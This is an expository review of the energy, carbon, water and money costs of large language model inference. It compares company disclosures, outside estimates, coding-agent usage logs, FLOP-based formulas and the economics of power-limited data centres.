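The 0.24 watt-hours is an unusual median because Google's method does not measure individual prompts. It divides each model's total energy by the number of prompts that model answered. Elsworth and colleagues then rank the models by this average, count prompts starting from the lowest until they reach half of the day's total, and report the average for the model at that point.

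Suppose an app uses three models:

| Invented model | Share of prompts | Average energy per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 0.10 Wh |
| Medium | 45% | 0.24 Wh |
| Large | 15% | 2.00 Wh |

The median prompt goes to the medium model, so the published figure is 0.24 watt-hours, while the mean over all prompts is 0.45. If the large model's energy use rose tenfold, the mean would rise to 3.15 and the published figure would stay at 0.24. If prompts moved from the medium model to the small one, raising the small model's share from 40% to 51%, the published figure would drop to 0.10 even though no model had become more efficient. A change in the mix of models can therefore account for part of any fall in the published figure over time, including the 33-fold fall Google reports for the year to May 2025.

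Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because energy per prompt is heavily skewed. A few prompts with very long texts, or prompts to models that few people use, consume a disproportionate share of the energy, and that share changes a lot over time. They argue that a mean would therefore poorly represent a typical user's prompt. This is a good reason to use the median when estimating the energy used by one ordinary message, but calculating Google's total requires the mean.

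In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) complains that the published median energy figures come with too little detail to interpret. Google does not state how many tokens the median prompt and its answer contain, which model produced the answer, or whether features such as web search are included. Without a token count, nobody outside the company can tell whether a rival's higher figure comes from a less efficient service or longer answers.

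### OpenAI's measurement

OpenAI first gave a public figure in June 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. He gave no method. *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact* (Joshi, 2025), written the week Google published its study, argues that this is part of a pattern in which companies release "curated nuggets of information" so that they, rather than their critics, shape the story. The Kogod School of Business at American University is less critical, calling Google's study a useful starting point but not a gold standard, because Google chose what to count and independent experts have criticised what it left out.

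In December 2026, OpenAI published *Inference Water and Energy Use* (Chun, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026), which found a median of 0.33 watt-hours per query to ChatGPT or Codex, the company's coding agent, in July 2026. The researchers sampled 0.1% of queries, including ones with images and audio, and traced each to the servers that processed it. Because OpenAI rents its data centres, they combined hourly readings of GPU energy with records from three cloud companies. They assigned each query a share of the electricity used by servers, cooling and idle equipment. They also counted networking, which Google had judged negligible, and capacity that was out of service.

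This answers part of Joshi's objection. The boundary is at least as wide as Google's, and Chun and colleagues publish averages and 90th percentiles alongside the median, which Google did not. But the three cloud companies provide only a little over a quarter of OpenAI's capacity for answering queries. If the other data centres have older chips or less efficient cooling, the true median could be higher.

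The two companies' medians do not show that ChatGPT uses more energy than Gemini for the same question. OpenAI's sample is 14 months newer and includes images, audio and coding work, while Google's covers only text prompts in its assistant. The companies also used different averaging methods, with OpenAI assigning energy to individual queries and Google assigning it to whole models.

### Estimates from outside the companies

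In 2023, Alex de Vries estimated that a ChatGPT query used 3 watt-hours, based on the specifications of NVIDIA's A100 chips, the presumed size of GPT-3.5 and guesses about the length of prompts and answers. People often described this as ten times the energy of a Google search. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) made a similar estimate for GPT-4o, a later model, and got about 0.3 watt-hours. Epoch AI attributes the tenfold difference to better models and chips, and to the original estimate assuming far too many tokens per query.

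Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, all of them at Microsoft, built a more detailed estimate. They did not measure Microsoft's own services. They calculated what large open models would use on a server with eight H100s that is always busy:

$$E_{\text{query}} = \frac{\text{PUE}}{3.6} \times \frac{P_{\text{server}} \times L_{\text{out}}}{\text{tokens per second}}$$

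$P_{\text{server}}$ is the server's power in kilowatts, $L_{\text{out}}$ is the number of output tokens, and dividing by 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours. The server draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, and the researchers assume it typically runs at about 70% of that, or 7.1 kilowatts. With a PUE of 1.2 and an answer of 300 tokens, a query uses 0.31 watt-hours if the server produces about 2,300 tokens per second across all its users. If it produced half as many at the same power, the energy per query would double.

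The speeds came from NVIDIA's published benchmarks of full servers. Oviedo and colleagues then ran the formula 10,000 times for each model with random values for power, PUE and answer length. For three models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median energy use was 0.31 watt-hours per query, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60. For long answers from reasoning models, with a median of 5,000 output tokens, the median energy use was 3.91 watt-hours, about 13 times as much, and the middle half of the results lay between 2.15 and 7.05.

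They expect their energy estimate to be too low for very long answers. Their speed data stopped at 4,000 output tokens, and they assumed a constant speed beyond that, although real servers slow down as the KV caches grow. They also fixed the input at 500 tokens, so the estimate does not apply to prompts that contain whole documents.

The energy use of closed models is harder to measure, because outsiders know neither their size nor their hardware. The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* estimates it by matching each closed model to the open models that perform most like it, then using power curves measured in more than 2,400 tests of open models on known hardware. It assumes the same chat or coding session, with the same number of tokens, for every model. This isolates the energy per token, but ignores that some models write far longer answers than others to the same request. The estimates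 can also be wrong if a company serves its model on hardware, or at batch sizes, that the tests did not cover.

The four methods draw their boundaries differently:

| Included in the headline figure | Elsworth and colleagues (Google) | Chun and colleagues (OpenAI) | Oviedo and colleagues (Microsoft) | Sustainable AI Group (CLEER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical chat query | 0.24 Wh, measured | 0.33 Wh, measured | 0.31 Wh, simulated | Varies by model, estimated |
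| Host processor and memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Idle machines | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cooling and power losses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network inside the data centre | No | Yes | No | No |
| Training | No | No | No | No |
| Hardware manufacture | In emissions only | No | No | In emissions only |

Several teams using very different methods estimated between 0.24 and 0.34 watt-hours, which is good evidence that an ordinary chat message uses a few tenths of a watt-hour. The estimates are weaker evidence for ranking the companies, because differences in what the researchers counted could account for the gaps between the figures.

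### Why tests with one request at a time run high

Some published measurements are several times higher than all of these, even though they come from real hardware. The best-known source is AI Energy Score, a project led by the AI company Hugging Face that gives models star ratings for efficiency. Its testers run every model on H100s with one request at a time, which keeps comparisons simple but leaves most of each chip's capacity unused.

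AI Energy Score found that Llama 3.1 70B used an average of 1.72 watt-hours per query. Two other teams ran the same model with many requests at once and measured 0.04 and 0.08 watt-hours. Those teams counted only the GPUs, but Oviedo and colleagues also included the rest of the server and the cooling in their simulation and got only 0.09. When they adjusted AI Energy Score's figure for a more compact number format, it fell to 1.01, still 11 times their own estimate.

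They found the same pattern in the International Energy Agency's estimates, which also assume no batching. The agency's figure was about 20 times theirs for the model Mixtral 8x22B and about 4 times theirs for DeepSeek-R1. They base their claim that many public estimates are 4 to 20 times too high on this comparison. As Microsoft employees, they have an interest in low figures, but the independent measurements of Llama 3.1 70B support them on this point.

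A test that runs one request at a time can still be useful for comparing the energy use of two models as a ratio. According to Bistline and colleagues, AI Energy Score found that reasoning models use about 30 times as much energy as standard ones, and 113 times in the worst case. Chung and colleagues compared reasoning with chat on Qwen 3 32B using full batches, and found that reasoning used 23 times as much energy. The ratio is less sensitive to batch size than the absolute figure because running one request at a time wastes energy for both models.

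### What the median leaves out

Oviedo and colleagues estimate that the median query uses 0.31 watt-hours, but their totals imply a much higher mean. They estimate that a service handling a billion ordinary queries a day would use 0.73 million kWh daily, an average of 0.73 watt-hours per query and more than twice the median. That total includes an extra 31% for uneven demand, spare servers and networking, which the median leaves out. Without the extra 31%, the mean is still 0.56 watt-hours, because the longest answers pull it up.

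They then replaced 10% of the queries with long reasoning queries. The total rose to 1.7 million kWh, or 1.7 watt-hours per query, and the long queries accounted for about 60% of it. The median would barely change. If every long query used more energy than a typical ordinary one, the new median would be at about the 56th percentile of the ordinary queries, or roughly 0.35 watt-hours. A company could report this median truthfully while its electricity use more than doubled.

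The share of heavy queries is growing. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. OpenAI's median covers ChatGPT and Codex together, so if most queries are still ordinary chat, this growth will barely affect it.

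### Coding agents

One message to a coding agent sets off a chain of requests. The model calls a tool to read a file, the user's computer sends back the contents, the model calls another tool to run a test, and so on. Each request includes the whole conversation so far. The server keeps the KV cache from the previous request so that it doesn't have to process the earlier tokens again. Providers bill these cached tokens at about a tenth of the price of new input.

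Couch, a software developer, analysed the logs of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His median session had 24 requests and about 592,000 tokens. He estimated the energy from Epoch AI's figure of 40 watt-hours for a query with about 100,000 input tokens, assuming that each kind of token uses energy in proportion to Anthropic's prices. This gave 390 watt-hours per million input tokens, 1,950 for output and 39 for cached input. On these figures, his median session used 41 watt-hours and his median day about 1,300. He calls the method napkin maths and points out that prices reflect business strategy as well as cost.

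The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather did the same with eight weeks of his own logs in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (August 2026). His 1,138 messages led to more than 14,000 requests and 3.2 billion tokens, 96% of them cached. He estimates that this used 170 kWh, with a range from 70 to 330, or about 150 watt-hours per message. His median session used about 600 watt-hours, roughly 15 times as much as Couch's, but processed about 17 times as many tokens. Their estimates of energy per token are therefore close, which is unsurprising, since both based their central figures on the price of cached tokens.

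Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, tested how much the answer depends on the method. They collected ten weeks of Claude Code use by one engineer, with 752 tasks and 0.99 billion tokens, 94.8% of them cached. They then put the tokens through two estimators. EcoLogits, an open-source tool, bases its estimate of GPU energy on output tokens alone. Their own model adds the energy of reading the cache, which grows with the length of the conversation multiplied by the length of the answer. Couch's factors, applied to the same tokens, land in between:

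| Method | Energy for ten weeks | Share from cached text | Energy per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoLogits | 9.9 kWh | None | 13 Wh |
| Couch's price-based factors | 67 kWh | 54% | 90 Wh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues' model | 248 kWh | About 85% | 330 Wh |

None of these totals was measured with a meter. Vartziotis and colleagues fitted their model to requests with 500 input tokens, while the engineer's requests averaged more than 250,000. They acknowledge that their figures are towards the high end of the plausible range. When they based the energy of cache reads on the energy an H100 uses to read its memory, their lower estimate of the total fell by a factor of 3.2.

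Direct measurements also suggest that cached text accounts for a smaller share of the energy. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) estimated the energy used by each kind of token from GPU energy readings for each request of a coding agent. On an A100, with a model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token, an output token took 967 millijoules, a new input token 30.5 and a cached token 1.36. Anthropic charges 2% as much for a cached token as for an output token, but in this test a cached token used 0.14% as much energy. With the measured values, cached text would account for about 20% of the GPU energy in the engineer's ten weeks, and output for 56%.

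These weights may not carry over to Claude, which is probably a much larger model. They also assign each cached token a fixed amount of energy, however long the answer is. The right share for very long conversations on a large commercial model is unknown, and only the providers have the meters to measure it.

An average coding task uses 40 times as much energy as OpenAI's median query by the lowest of the three totals (13 watt-hours), and 1,000 times as much by the highest. A "query" is therefore a poor unit for comparing a chat service with a coding agent. Hausfather compares using it to measuring driving by the number of trips.

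Anyone who repeats these calculations has to check the logs first. Claude Code writes the same usage record several times for one response, and Hausfather found that adding up every line would have inflated his token count by a factor of 2.2. The main log can also undercount tokens when the agent hands work to subagents (separate copies of the assistant with their own conversations), because it records only each subagent's last request. Vartziotis and colleagues found that it undercounted the subagents' tokens tenfold. Correcting this raised their total energy estimate by only 5%, partly because most of the subagents' requests ran on a small model.

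Users control the length of a conversation. In the engineer's sessions, cached text per request grew 5.3-fold from the first tenth of a session to the last, but only 1.4-fold within a single task. Vartziotis and colleagues calculate that starting a new session for every task would have cut their estimate by 61%. The real saving would be smaller, because the agent would sometimes have to find lost information again.

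### Carbon and water

Emissions per query depend on how the electricity is generated as well as how much is used, and companies can calculate them in two ways. A location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid. A market-based figure credits the company with clean electricity it has contracted to buy, wherever its servers are.

Google's published figure of 0.03 grams of CO2e for its median prompt is market-based. Elsworth and colleagues calculated it using 94 grams per kWh, Google's net rate for 2024 after crediting its clean energy purchases. The location-based rate, which doesn't credit those purchases, was 345 grams per kWh. At that rate, emissions from the prompt's electricity would be 0.083 grams, and the total including hardware would be 0.093 grams, about three times the published figure.

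The objection to the market-based figure is that the servers draw on the same grid as everyone else, whatever the company has bought. Bistline and colleagues argue that the figure reflects a provider's purchasing decisions and gives providers a reason to buy clean power. They also say it could mislead, because a company could assign its clean electricity to one product and report almost no emissions for it, without buying any more. They recommend publishing both the market-based and location-based figures.

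OpenAI's median of 0.15 grams is five times Google's, although its median energy is only 1.4 times as high. Much of the difference comes from the accounting. For sites in the United States, Chun and colleagues matched each request to the regional grid in the hour it ran, which is closer to the location-based method. The *CLEER Dashboard* defaults to 640 grams per kWh, for a data centre running on its own gas generators, and a PUE of 1.45. With those defaults, the same work on the same servers produces about nine times the electricity emissions it would with Google's rate and PUE.

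Water figures differ even more widely. OpenAI's *How much water and electricity does AI use?* cites early estimates that a 100-word email took a bottle of water. In 2025 the French AI company Mistral reported 45 millilitres of water and 1.14 grams of CO2e for a 400-token answer, based on an assessment of its model's whole life cycle. Google's figure is 0.26 millilitres, which covers only the water its data centres use, mostly for cooling. OpenAI's is 0.002 millilitres at the data centre, but Chun and colleagues estimate another 0.91 at the power stations that supply it. Comparing only the on-site figures would make Google's service appear to use 130 times as much water as OpenAI's, but would leave out almost all of the water used for a ChatGPT query.

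## How do joules, computing work and money convert into one another?

Most people who want to know a model's energy use cannot measure it, so they try to estimate it from the model's size, the chips it runs on or its price. Converting joules into the cost of electricity only requires multiplying by the electricity price. Converting FLOPs or dollars into joules can give an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten or more, because chips use most of their energy for things other than arithmetic and most of a token's price pays for things other than electricity.

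### From model size to joules

To produce a token, a dense model multiplies each of its parameters by a number and adds the result to a running total. These two operations per parameter mean that a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOPs per token. *Position* uses this rule, which gives about 2 billion FLOPs per token for a model with 1 billion parameters and 800 billion for one with 405 billion. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count. The rule leaves out the computation needed to attend to earlier text, which grows with the length of the conversation.

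The chip's specifications supply the other half of the estimate. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second on 16-bit numbers and draws up to 700 watts, so at its peak it uses 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP. Qwen3 32B needs 64 billion FLOPs per token:

$$64 \times 10^{9} \times 0.7 \times 10^{-12} \approx 0.045 \text{ J}$$

When Verma ran this model on an H100 with 64 requests, each token took 0.30 joules, nearly seven times the estimate. The chip drew 446 watts, so it was producing about 1,490 tokens and performing 95 trillion FLOPs every second. It was using almost two-thirds of its maximum power to run at a tenth of its peak arithmetic speed. With a single request, each token took 12.85 joules, about 290 times the estimate.

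Training keeps chips much busier than inference does. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites GPU clusters running at 45% to 55% of theoretical speed, and notes that the overheads that slow them apply mainly to training. *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2025) found that FLOP-based estimates can fall well short of measured inference energy when they assume ideal utilisation.

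The University of Illinois rule of thumb came much closer for the same model because it already includes most of this loss. The rule is 100 billion multiplications per joule, or 200 billion FLOPs per joule counting the matching additions, which is a seventh of what the H100 achieves at its peak.

Datasheet figures can change a conversion by another factor of two. *Position* lists the H100's peak as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second in one table and uses 10¹⁵ in a worked example. NVIDIA's higher figure applies only when half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip, which is not the case in ordinary language models.

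### Why a FLOP has no fixed energy

A FLOP can involve 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and the H100 performs twice as many 16-bit operations per second as 32-bit ones. Compressing a model's stored parameters leaves the FLOP count unchanged, but in Verma's tests it cut the energy used by Qwen3 32B by 24% to 36%.

Small batches also make a chip do unnecessary arithmetic. GPUs multiply matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill any gaps with zeros. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on an A100 with batches of 1 to 32 requests. At worst the chip performed 64 times as many matrix FLOPs as the model required, and this padding used up to 20.5% of the dynamic energy.

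Moving data matters more than either. *TokenJoule* is a tool for estimating energy from a chip's parts, and it takes these values for the A100 from published measurements and specifications:

| Operation on an A100 | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit FLOP in the matrix units | 0.70 pJ |
| One 16-bit FLOP in the general-purpose vector units | 13 pJ |
| Moving one byte in a core's own memory | 13 pJ |
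| Moving one byte in the chip's shared cache | 38 pJ |
| Sending one byte to another GPU | 64 pJ |
| Moving one byte to or from main memory | 105 pJ |

Reading a 16-bit (two-byte) parameter from main memory uses 210 picojoules, while the two FLOPs performed with it use 1.4 picojoules. A chip that serves one request at a time therefore uses 150 times as much energy to fetch each parameter as to compute with it. If the chip serves 150 requests in a batch, it fetches each parameter once for all of them, so fetching and computing use equal amounts of energy.

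The H100 is similar. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 11.68 picojoules per bit for the H100's main memory. At that rate, reading the 64 gigabytes of Qwen3 32B once takes 6 joules, nearly half of the 12.85 joules that Verma measured for a single request. The arithmetic takes about 0.03 joules.

### Formulas checked against meters

Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues wanted to estimate the energy of a request on an H100 without measuring it. Their formula adds the energy of arithmetic to the energy of memory traffic:

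$$E = 0.52 \text{ pJ} \times \text{FLOPs} + 11.68 \text{ pJ} \times \text{bits moved}$$

When only the model's size is known, they offer a shortcut that drops the memory term and assumes six FLOPs per parameter. It gives 0.0998 joules per output token for Qwen3 32B, a third of Verma's measurement. Six is the usual count for training, which also involves working backwards through the network to adjust the parameters. Generating a token takes only two FLOPs per parameter, and with that count the shortcut would give 0.033 joules, a ninth of the measurement. The extra FLOPs happen to make up for part of the omitted memory energy.

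The full formula does better. For requests with 500 input and 500 output tokens, it was 27% too high for a model with 8 billion parameters and 23% too high for one with 24 billion, but 5% too low for 70 billion and 27% too low for 72 billion. Its errors would probably be larger elsewhere, because the researchers had calibrated it on data from the same study they compared it with. The formula has six calibrated coefficients, and the comparison covers four models.

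*TokenJoule* avoids this problem by fitting nothing to language-model runs. It works out which programs the GPU will run and counts the FLOPs and the bytes moved at each level of memory. It then multiplies each count by its energy and adds the chip's idle power multiplied by the running time:

$$E = \sum_i N_i e_i + P_{\text{static}} T$$

$N_i$ is the number of operations of one kind, $e_i$ is the energy each takes, and $T$ is the running time. On A100s, the average error for inference was 3.4% with one GPU and 6.8% with several. On 81 runs measured by another team, the average error was 9.5%, compared with 16.1% for that team's own calibrated tool. For the H100, Karfakis and colleagues checked the operation counts but not the energy.

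The most accurate formula does not count FLOPs at all. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, a later paper from the team behind *TokenPowerBench*, estimate the GPU energy of one output token as

$$e = c + \alpha \frac{M}{B} + \beta K (L + 1) + P \tau$$

$M$ is the size of the model's parameters in gigabytes, and $B$ is the number of tokens the chip produces per step, so $M/B$ is each token's share of reading the model. $K$ is the size of the KV cache for one token of conversation, and $L$ is the average length of the conversation. $\tau$ is the time per token. The other four letters are constants that the researchers fit separately for each combination of model, chip and software. In 374 runs they left out of the fitting, on three models and two generations of NVIDIA chips, the average for every setting was within 3.73% of the measurement.

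That accuracy depends on access to the machine, because the formula's constants and the time per token in these tests both come from measurements. The formula can explain why one setting uses more energy than another, but it can't give a figure for a closed model on unknown hardware.

| Method | What the user has to know | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 FLOPs per parameter at the H100's peak efficiency | Model size, chip | 7 times too low with 64 requests, 290 times with one |
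| Shortcut from Vartziotis and colleagues | Model size, chip | 3 times too low with 64 requests |
| Their full formula | Model's design, request length | 5% to 27%, on data used to calibrate it |
| *TokenJoule* | Model's design, software, chip's parts | 3.4% to 6.8% on inference, 9.5% on another team's data |
| *The Token-Energy Law* | Measured speed and constants for that machine | At most 3.73% |

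### Chip-hours and H100-equivalents

A chip-hour is one accelerator occupied for one hour. Cloud companies rent chips this way, so the unit converts easily into money. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026), a study of machine translation, prices work on its own GPUs with a formula from Zhuang and colleagues:

$$\text{cost per GPU-hour} \approx \text{depreciation} + \text{power} + \text{maintenance}$$

Depreciation is the chip's purchase price spread over the hours the owner expects to use it. Those hours depend on the chip's working life and utilisation, which the owner can only guess when buying it.

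Chip-hours are a poor guide to energy use. An H100 uses 0.07 kWh in an idle hour and up to 0.7 kWh in a busy one. Even among busy chips, Karfakis and colleagues found A100 runs with durations within 10% of each other that differed in energy per GPU by a factor of up to 6.6.

To add up different kinds of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, usually by dividing each chip's peak FLOPs per second by the H100's. By that count, the H200 is worth one H100, since only its memory is better, and AMD's MI300X is worth about 1.3. The ranking can reverse on real workloads. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning enough chips to produce a million tokens at $0.73 for the H200 and $3.32 for the MI300X, when each user gets 37 tokens per second. Much of the gap is probably due to software that suits one chip better than the other.

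The conversion from chips to tokens is just as imprecise for a whole industry. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that the world's AI chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second in late 2025 if they had all run a model like Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The estimate varies fortyfold with the length of the conversations, even though the number of H100-equivalents stays the same.

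### What the electricity costs

The cost of electricity for a million tokens follows directly from the energy per token:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{J per token} \times 10^{6}}{3.6 \times 10^{6}} \times \text{overhead} \times \text{price per kWh}$$

For Qwen3 32B on science problems, Chung and colleagues' 0.312 joules per output token and Google's overhead factor of 1.72 give:

$$\frac{312{,}000}{3{,}600{,}000} \times 1.72 \times \$0.08 \approx \$0.012$$

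A million tokens take 0.149 kWh. At 8 US cents per kWh, a little below the US industrial average, that costs 1.2 cents. At the average commercial price of 14.47 cents per kWh, it costs 2.2 cents.

Google's overhead factor may not apply to another company's data centre, but changing it does not alter the cost very much. Chung and colleagues cite estimates that accelerators use 50% to 70% of a data centre's energy, which would make the factor 1.4 to 2.0 and the cost 1.0 to 1.4 cents.

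DeepInfra, a company that hosts open models, lists prices of $0.28 per million output tokens and $0.08 per million input tokens on its *Qwen3-32B* page. Electricity, at 1.2 cents, is about 4% of the output price.

### What fills the gap

The data scientist Hadley Wickham (2026), in *How much do tokens really cost?*, priced a server for Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The server has eight NVIDIA GB300 chips and costs $550,000, which he assumes the owner borrows at 8% interest over three years. He used the AI model Claude to help with the estimates and says it may have led him astray. At 75% utilisation, the server processes about 93 billion tokens a month:

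| Monthly cost | Amount | Per million tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan for the server | $17,000 | 18 cents | 74% |
| Space in a data centre | $3,750 | 4 cents | 16% |
| Electricity | $700 | 0.8 cents | 3% |
| Bandwidth | $600 | 0.6 cents | 3% |
| Other items | about $950 | 1 cent | 4% |
| Total | about $23,000 | 25 cents | 100% |

The loan accounts for most of the cost, as it does in larger models of data centres. Nexithon Technologies' *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* (2026) describes a model by a University of Texas researcher and three Microsoft engineers in which computing equipment accounts for 60% to 70% of a data centre's annual cost.

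Wickham's total also agrees with market rents. Eight GB300s at about $4 an hour each would cost $23,000 a month, although that figure already includes the data centre. His assumptions about the chips' life and how busy they are matter much more than the price of electricity:

| Change to Wickham's assumptions | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| None | $0.25 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $0.25 |
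| Owner sells the server for $150,000 after three years | $0.21 |
| Owner replaces the chips every two years, as in the Microsoft model | $0.33 |
| Utilisation of 50% | $0.37 |
| Utilisation of 30% | $0.62 |

Wickham's 75% utilisation is optimistic, because *Position* reports an observed range of 30% to 70%. His speed of 6,000 tokens per second per chip comes from a SemiAnalysis benchmark. A host that promises faster replies gets fewer tokens from the same chips. In SemiAnalysis's H200 test, raising each user's speed from 37 to 41 tokens per second raised the cost from $0.73 to $0.83.

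The choice of price to compare with the cost also matters. Wickham compares his cost of 25 cents per million tokens with $1.13, the average price at several large hosts if coding agents read 20 tokens for every one they write and 95% of the input comes from the cache. At that price, customers would pay 4.5 times what the server costs. But in his own six months of use, only one Kimi K3 token in 133 was output, and he paid an average of $0.69 per million tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* bases its costs on recorded coding-agent sessions and counts every token, including the cached ones that make up most of each request. If those sessions resemble Wickham's, customers pay 2.8 times the cost of the server, and at 30% utilisation almost nothing is left over.

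The surplus has to cover staff, spare capacity and profit, as well as research if the company trained the model itself. Wickham estimates that training Kimi K3 cost several hundred million dollars but leaves this out of the calculation. If training cost $300 million, Moonshot would need about 200 such servers, busy for three years, to earn it back at a surplus of 44 cents per million tokens. Other hosts can download the model without paying for its training, which is one reason prices for open models are a poor guide to prices for closed ones.

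Chip time also explains most of the price of Qwen3 32B. A B200 draws at most 1,000 watts, so at 0.312 joules per token it can produce at most 3,200 tokens per second, or 11.5 million an hour. If it rented for $4 an hour, like the newer GB300, the rent would be at least 35 cents per million tokens, or at least 17 cents on ordinary chat, which takes 0.151 joules per token. DeepInfra charges 28 cents and probably pays less than $4 an hour for the older chip. Its margin could therefore be thin, although its price is 23 times the cost of the electricity.

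### Can a price stand in for joules?

In a second post, *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, Wickham (2026) estimated energy use from spending. He calculated that Kimi K3 used 0.14 kWh per million tokens and divided this by the $0.69 he paid for them, which gave 0.20 kWh per dollar. He then applied that rate to his whole AI bill of $5,871, most of it for closed models, and got about 1,200 kWh. He justified the method by assuming that electricity is the main cost of serving one more token.

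His figure of 0.14 kWh per million tokens is too high by his own numbers. He starts from the 15.9 kilowatts that the server and its cooling draw at full load, and adds 10% because a chip at 75% load uses more energy per token. He then divides by 75% of the server's full-load token output, which counts the same loss twice. A server that draws 30% of its full-load power when idle draws 13.1 kilowatts at 75% load, which gives 0.10 kWh per million tokens. His energy use would then be about 860 kWh. At 0.10 kWh per million tokens, the $700 in his first post implies a plausible electricity price of 7.4 cents per kWh.

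The assumption that energy follows price is a bigger problem. Electricity may well be the main extra cost of one more token on a server that is already running, but the price also has to pay for the server, and electricity is 3% of his own cost estimate. Prices also vary a lot when energy probably does not:

- For Kimi K3 and the same mix of tokens, Wickham lists 21 hosts with average prices from $0.59 to $1.81 per million tokens.
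- *Position* records that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, charged $0.88 per million output tokens for its V4-Pro model during a promotion and $3.51 otherwise.
- One host on OpenRouter's *Qwen3 32B* page, from a marketplace for AI models, charges $0.57 per million output tokens for standard service and $0.224 for a cheaper tier, which may use somewhat larger batches.

Price lists also charge the same for every output token, although the energy it takes depends on the request.

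Falling prices are an equally uncertain sign of falling energy use. *Photons = Tokens* attributes the drop in prices to six causes. Better chips, lower precision, better software and smaller models also reduce energy use. The paper counts the other two, better training methods and competition between open models, as reducing only the price. Its classification of training methods is debatable, since a better-trained small model can save energy by replacing a larger one.

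The price of tokens sets a ceiling on the energy used to generate them, provided the host doesn't sell at a loss. A host that charges $0.28 per million tokens and pays 8 cents per kWh loses money if a million tokens take more than 3.5 kWh, which is 12.6 joules per token for the whole data centre. That ceiling is 23 times the estimate for Qwen3 32B, which is 0.54 joules with overhead, so it can rule out an absurd claim and not much else. It also fails for subscriptions. Wickham cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a $200 monthly plan can include between $2,000 and $10,000 worth of tokens.

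If one host serves the same model at the same price tier, a larger bill for the same mix of tokens means the host used more energy. Comparing energy use across companies requires a measurement or a formula based on the hardware.

### When power runs out before chips

Electricity is a small part of a token's cost, but a shortage of it can limit how many tokens a data centre produces. *Position* therefore uses a formula that caps output at the lower of the limits set by computing capacity and power. The formula's form comes from the economist Wassily Leontief, whose models combine inputs in fixed proportions, so extra chips cannot make up for a lack of power.

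The power that reaches the computers is the site's supply divided by its PUE. With a PUE of 1.56, the industry average that the paper cites, a one-megawatt supply delivers 641 kilowatts to them, and with a PUE of 1.09 it delivers 917 kilowatts. The site with the lower PUE can therefore produce 43% more tokens from the same supply, as long as its owner has enough chips to use the extra power.

When power is the limit, a saved kWh is worth much more than its price. Wickham's server produces about 9.9 million tokens per kWh, which sell for $6.80 at the price he paid. Subtracting $2.40 for the extra servers and their running costs leaves $4.40, about 60 times the price of the electricity. This assumes the owner can buy more servers and find customers for all the extra tokens. If chips or customers are the limit instead, a saved kWh is worth only the 7 or 8 cents it would have cost.

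To work out which case applies, *Position* compares the power available for each unit of computing capacity with the energy the workload needs per FLOP. Power is the limit if

$$\frac{\text{power}}{\text{FLOPs per second}} < \frac{\text{joules per token}}{\text{FLOPs per token}}$$

The paper's example uses 3.5 joules and 400 billion FLOPs per token, or about 9 picojoules per FLOP. An H100 running at peak speed supplies only 0.7 picojoules per FLOP, so power is the limit. The paper then assumes the chip runs 5 to 10 times slower in real conditions and concludes that computing becomes the limit. But at those speeds the chip still supplies only 3.5 to 7 picojoules per FLOP, which is less than 9, so power remains the limit. The example also gives its model about 65 billion parameters, although 400 billion FLOPs per token corresponds to 200 billion.

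The test has to use the power a site can supply. If it used the power the chips draw, the two ratios it compares would always be equal, because a running chip's watts divided by its FLOPs per second equals its joules per token divided by its FLOPs per token. In practice, a site is short of power when its supply cannot run all the chips its owner could buy and keep busy.

*Position* acknowledges that its model describes only the short run. Over a longer period, better chips and packaging could let owners substitute computing equipment for power. Whether a site counts as short of power depends on whether its owner uses peak or actual speed, so the paper asks operators to state which. It does not predict prices or which countries will lead in AI, and it mostly leaves out training. It also argues that a power shortage can last, because new power plants and transmission lines take five to ten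 years to build.

### Tokens per megawatt

Operators who are short of power compare systems by throughput per megawatt, which is the inverse of energy per token:

$$\text{tokens per second per megawatt} = \frac{10^{6}}{\text{J per token}}$$

With overhead included, the science problems on Qwen3 32B take 0.54 joules per token, so a megawatt produces about 1.9 million tokens per second. Ordinary chat on the same model and chip takes 0.26 joules per token, so a megawatt produces about 3.9 million tokens per second.

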